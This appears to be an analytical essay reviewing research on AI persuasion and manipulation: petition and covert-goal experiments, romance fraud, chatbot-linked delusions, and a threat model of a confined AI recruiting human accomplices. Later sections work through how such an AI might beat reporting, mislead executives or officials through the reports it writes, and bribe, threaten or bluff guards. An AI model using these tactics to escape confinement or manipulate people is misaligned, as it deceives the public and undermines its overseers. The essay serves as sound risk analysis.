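Giving 21p to a children's charity is not against anyone's interests, so this is evidence of persuasion, not manipulation. The same is true of a related study of petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 British adults were asked to sign real petitions, eight in all, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree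 to receive emails from the organisation. A seven-minute conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The researchers also compared different versions of the AI. The versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures, which suggests that people weren't signing because the AI had changed their minds. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in one experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the other. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but it was the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures (16.2 points). An AI that could mix all the strategies got the most, at 23.7 points.

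The correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, and they are imprecise because there were few versions. By a standard approximation, the true value of the 0.05 correlation could be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.55. The finding about facts is better supported because it appeared in both experiments.

Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The AI was therefore good at getting sympathisers to do something they approved of but hadn't got round to, which is very different from getting people to act against their own judgment.

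These results also cast doubt on the earlier suggestion to limit how many words a confined AI may write. That limit removed the AI's lead in changing opinions, where the volume of facts seems to matter. It may do less to stop an AI from getting a guard to do something, because a request can be short. Nobody has yet tested the limit on an AI asking people to sign petitions or donate.

### An AI with a hidden aim

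Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in each conversation, such as steering someone towards a riskier investment fund. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and another, with the same goal, not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, an automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first version's messages and 8.8% of the second's.

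The manipulative version was usually no more successful than the other. Both generally beat the one-sided flip cards on policy and finance, with few clear differences between the two versions. People's beliefs changed more when the model used some tactics, but less when it appealed to guilt and fear. This doesn't prove that these appeals backfire, because a model may turn to them when someone is already resisting.

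The finance task was the only one in which the AI was clearly better than the cards at getting people to commit money. Participants could stake a small extra bonus on the investment plan they had just chosen, and were told they might double it, get it back or lose half. If those outcomes were equally likely, £1 would return about £1.17 on average, so accepting was hardly against their interests. In the health task, people could give up part of their bonus to try a food supplement, and the AI had no clear advantage over the cards. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training may have made it duller on health, and that the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, may have been unusually convincing.

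In short conversations with little at stake, deliberate manipulation had little more effect than ordinary one-sided argument. It could matter more over weeks, when a manipulator has time to build trust.

### Romance fraud

Human criminals already use text to get strangers to hand over their savings. In romance fraud, they befriend or court someone online for weeks or months before steering them into a fake investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). So text can lead some people to act disastrously against their own interests, although the criminals sometimes add pictures or a brief video call.

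Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and win their trust, mostly through scripted messages. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily, for example to translate or polish messages. None described an AI that ran the whole fraud. Trafficked workers were still cheaper, and senior staff took over when it was time to get the money.

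The researchers also ran an experiment in which 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with a human and an AI for a week, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human persuaded 18%. The volunteers reported trusting the AI more.

Those percentages amount to about ten people against four. The two partners recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, and some volunteers may have preferred the first. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not criminals with months of practice. The volunteers had also signed up for a study of online relationships, so they had less reason for suspicion than someone who gets a message from a stranger. The experiment does suggest that an AI can pass for a person and win trust over a week of text, but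 installing a free app is much less risky than emptying a savings account.

The success of human fraudsters is also weak evidence of how easy most people are to fool, because fraudsters drop anyone who seems sceptical, unresponsive or short of money. If they contact enough people, they can find many victims even with a very low success rate.

### Delusions linked to chatbots

Some people have lost touch with reality during long exchanges with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of 19 of them, which contain about 391,000 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Nine people had developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. Some believed they had supernatural powers or that somebody was watching them.

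Estimates of how common this is come from hospitals and from OpenAI. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched patients' records at a medical centre in Tennessee, and Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search in Denmark. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an estimate based on the company's users.

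| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients receiving mental health care whose psychosis chatbot use had apparently worsened | 28 of 215,712 (0.013%) |
| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients whose illness chatbot use had apparently worsened | 38 of nearly 54,000 (0.07%) |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | About 0.07% |

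The last two figures match only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of illness, whether or not the chatbot had anything to do with it. At that rate, 70,000 out of every 100 million users would show such signs each week. The company warns that such rare events are hard to measure, since even a very accurate detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The hospital figures are undercounts, because they miss every patient whose doctor didn't write down anything about a chatbot. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, thinks it found only a small fraction of the cases.

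Psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots cause psychosis. Karthik Sarma, interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, has a patient who showers a lot during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and Sarma thinks heavy chatbot use may sometimes be a symptom in the same way. Chatbots might also make an episode worse or bring it on sooner, but Sarma thinks they are unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability.

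Østergaard is more worried. He argues that chatbots tend to confirm what users already believe, which is dangerous for someone with a delusion, and he calls their use risky for people with severe mental illness. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't prove a causal link. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the research, concludes that the evidence so far can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

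Individual cases can be just as hard to interpret. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot seemed to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. As the title indicates, they attribute the episode itself to substances. Suicides are also hard to attribute to chatbots. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With that many users already at risk, some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect, so a death that follows chatbot use doesn't by itself prove a lawsuit's allegation that the chatbot caused it.

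Companies could produce better evidence when they update their chatbots. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses to severe mental health symptoms by about 65%. If a company gave such an update to a random half of its users first, comparing the two groups' later symptoms would show whether the chatbot's replies mattered. Without such a trial, researchers can test only what chatbots write. *DelusionEval* (2026) used conversations from 18 affected people to test current models and found that the models still behave in ways linked to these spirals.

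*Slightly super persuasion will do* presents the cases as clear evidence that existing AI can "hack" people into serving its interests. That claim is too strong, even if chatbots cause some of the harm. A chatbot can do such harm just by agreeing with people, whereas a persuader with its own goal has to lead them to a conclusion it has chosen. Few of the people in these cases seem to have done anything a chatbot had planned for them.

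### A vulnerable minority or a general weakness

The Tennessee study was unlikely to find many people with no history of mental health problems, because the researchers searched only the records of people receiving mental health care. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, and the researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in three. Given how the patients were found, these figures are weak evidence that only a vulnerable minority is in danger. Also, 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, so a history of psychosis would not have identified them in advance.

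Vulnerability can also be temporary. The fraudsters in Gressel and colleagues' study look for lonely people, and someone may be lonely for only a year after a divorce. Far more people may therefore be easy to manipulate at some point in their lives than are easy to manipulate today.

How many people a more persuasive AI could harm also depends on whether vulnerable people differ from everyone else in kind or only in degree. Suppose susceptibility follows a bell curve, and today's chatbots could talk 1 person in 1,000 into something ruinous. An AI that could persuade people one standard deviation less susceptible would succeed with 18 in 1,000, and at two standard deviations it would succeed with 138. But if the 1 in 1,000 have an illness that nobody else has, a more persuasive AI might succeed with almost no one else. *Slightly super persuasion will do* assumes something like the bell curve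 when it predicts that smarter models will affect more typical people.

The 2026 experiments found small changes of opinion in nearly every group, which fits the idea of a general human weakness. Nobody knows whether ruinous acts follow the same pattern. Researchers could test this by comparing users who spend the same amount of time with different models, to see whether more persuasive models harm more people. We can't tell from the existing records. In Tennessee, 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were presumably growing at the same time.

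### Many attempts and one chosen person

An AI that can use anyone as an accomplice can succeed even if only a small minority of people are vulnerable. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have about a 99.3% chance of at least one success, though an attempt on a person chosen in advance would still have a 99% chance of failing.

The 99.3% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may not be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a well-publicised warning has made everyone immune, and that otherwise each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts drops to about 10%. If all 500 people would react the same way, it is only 1%. An AI could make its attempts more independent by telling different people different stories, but a spam filter or a shared workplace rule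 may still block them all.

People may also report the attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, each failure leads to a report with probability *r*, and the first report ends the whole effort, then even with unlimited attempts the AI's chance of success is only

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)r}.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p*), the AI's chance of succeeding before it is first reported is about 50% if 1 failure in 100 leads to a report, and about 9% if 1 in 10 does. A laboratory could lower the AI's chances by having guards report every odd request and shutting the AI down after the first report. The public has much less protection, because a report usually closes one account and the sender can open another. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of romance fraudsters.

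Once recruited, an accomplice also has to do what the AI asked, do it properly and keep quiet about it. If each has a 50% chance, a 1% success rate at recruitment becomes about 0.1% for the whole plan. The AI can make up for this with more attempts, but each attempt gives someone another chance to report it.

### Whether a slight advantage is enough

An AI that can make many attempts, or has access to the right few people, may not need to be much more persuasive than a human. *Slightly super persuasion will do* defends this view against a friend of the author who compares power to an efficient market, where easy gains soon disappear. The friend points out that software stays the same while someone looks for a way to break in, whereas people notice strange events and push back.

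The post replies that dictators have repeatedly overcome this resistance, so an AI could overcome it by helping some of them. A dictator with Stalin's power can order people to build whatever the AI needs, and modern surveillance would make disloyal subordinates easier to catch. If adults proved too hard to convert, the post adds, an AI could start with children, as religions have done. That would take many years, which gives a society plenty of time to notice.

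A reader of the post imagined a smaller scenario, in which a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, might attract a handful of talented people who would never otherwise have worked together. They would cooperate because they all trusted it, and might start working on its behalf without being asked. The reader thought five people with different skills could achieve a great deal this way, but also noted that the people who fall in love with chatbots mostly don't seem to be the engineers and security experts such a group would need.

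The post's other route is to persuade the heads of AI companies. It argues that they are easier to win over than most people because their jobs select for optimism about AI and because people tend to think well of what they have built. But they have colleagues, boards and competitors watching for mistakes, and they presumably know more than most about how AI can mislead. The AI would also have to persuade these particular people, so the favourable arithmetic for 500 strangers doesn't apply.

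Daily contact might change that. If an AI had an independent 1% chance of misleading an executive each day, it would have about a 97% chance of succeeding within a year. But someone who saw through a trick on Monday is likely to see through it on Tuesday too, and may start to distrust the AI.

An AI adviser might avoid that distrust by asking people to believe things that are only slightly odd. It would probably fail to convince a politician that 1 + 1 = 3, but it might convince them that a long-serving aide was secretly working against them, especially if it also wrote the reports and summarised the emails that seemed to confirm this. The danger is much greater for an office that relies on one AI for everything than for an office that uses several AIs or checks the original documents.

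The most convincing objection to the idea of mass recruitment is limited access. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI may be unable to reach its targets or hold their attention outside a paid survey. In the petition experiments, the best strategy beat the worst by only 7.5 percentage points, which led them to suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique.

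Societies adapt to manipulation, but not always quickly. Romance fraud has been in the news for years, and people still fall for it. People learn to recognise a trick after enough of them have noticed it, so adaptation works better against thousands of crude attempts than against one adviser whose victim never realises they were manipulated.

If everyone had a persuasive AI, rival AIs could cancel out each other's advantage. One reader of the post thought that making such AI widely available would lead more people to compete for power and spread power more evenly. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that it could help small charities compete with rich ones, but they warn that when both sides depend on the same few companies, those companies can decide what their models will and won't argue for. Rival campaigns using the same model would likewise offer little protection if that model had aims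 of its own.

### Bribes and threats

An AI with money might pay its accomplices instead of persuading them. If it honestly offers a technician £200 to mix two vials, and the technician agrees for the money, this is ordinary hiring, or bribery if the job breaks a duty the technician owes to someone else. The technician's agreement is very little evidence of how persuasive the AI is, because the AI only had to tell them about the payment. A threat the AI can carry out is similar because the person is responding to real harm, and it is coercion because they can no longer refuse safely.

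If the £200 doesn't exist, or the AI can't carry out its threat, the technician has acted on a false belief created by the text, so this is manipulation by text alone. An AI that is confined and has no money can only bluff or make promises about the future. If it promises to cure a guard's sick daughter after it is released, the case is hard to classify, because the AI might be able to keep that promise. But the cure doesn't exist yet when the guard has to decide, so the AI still has to persuade the guard to believe the promise.
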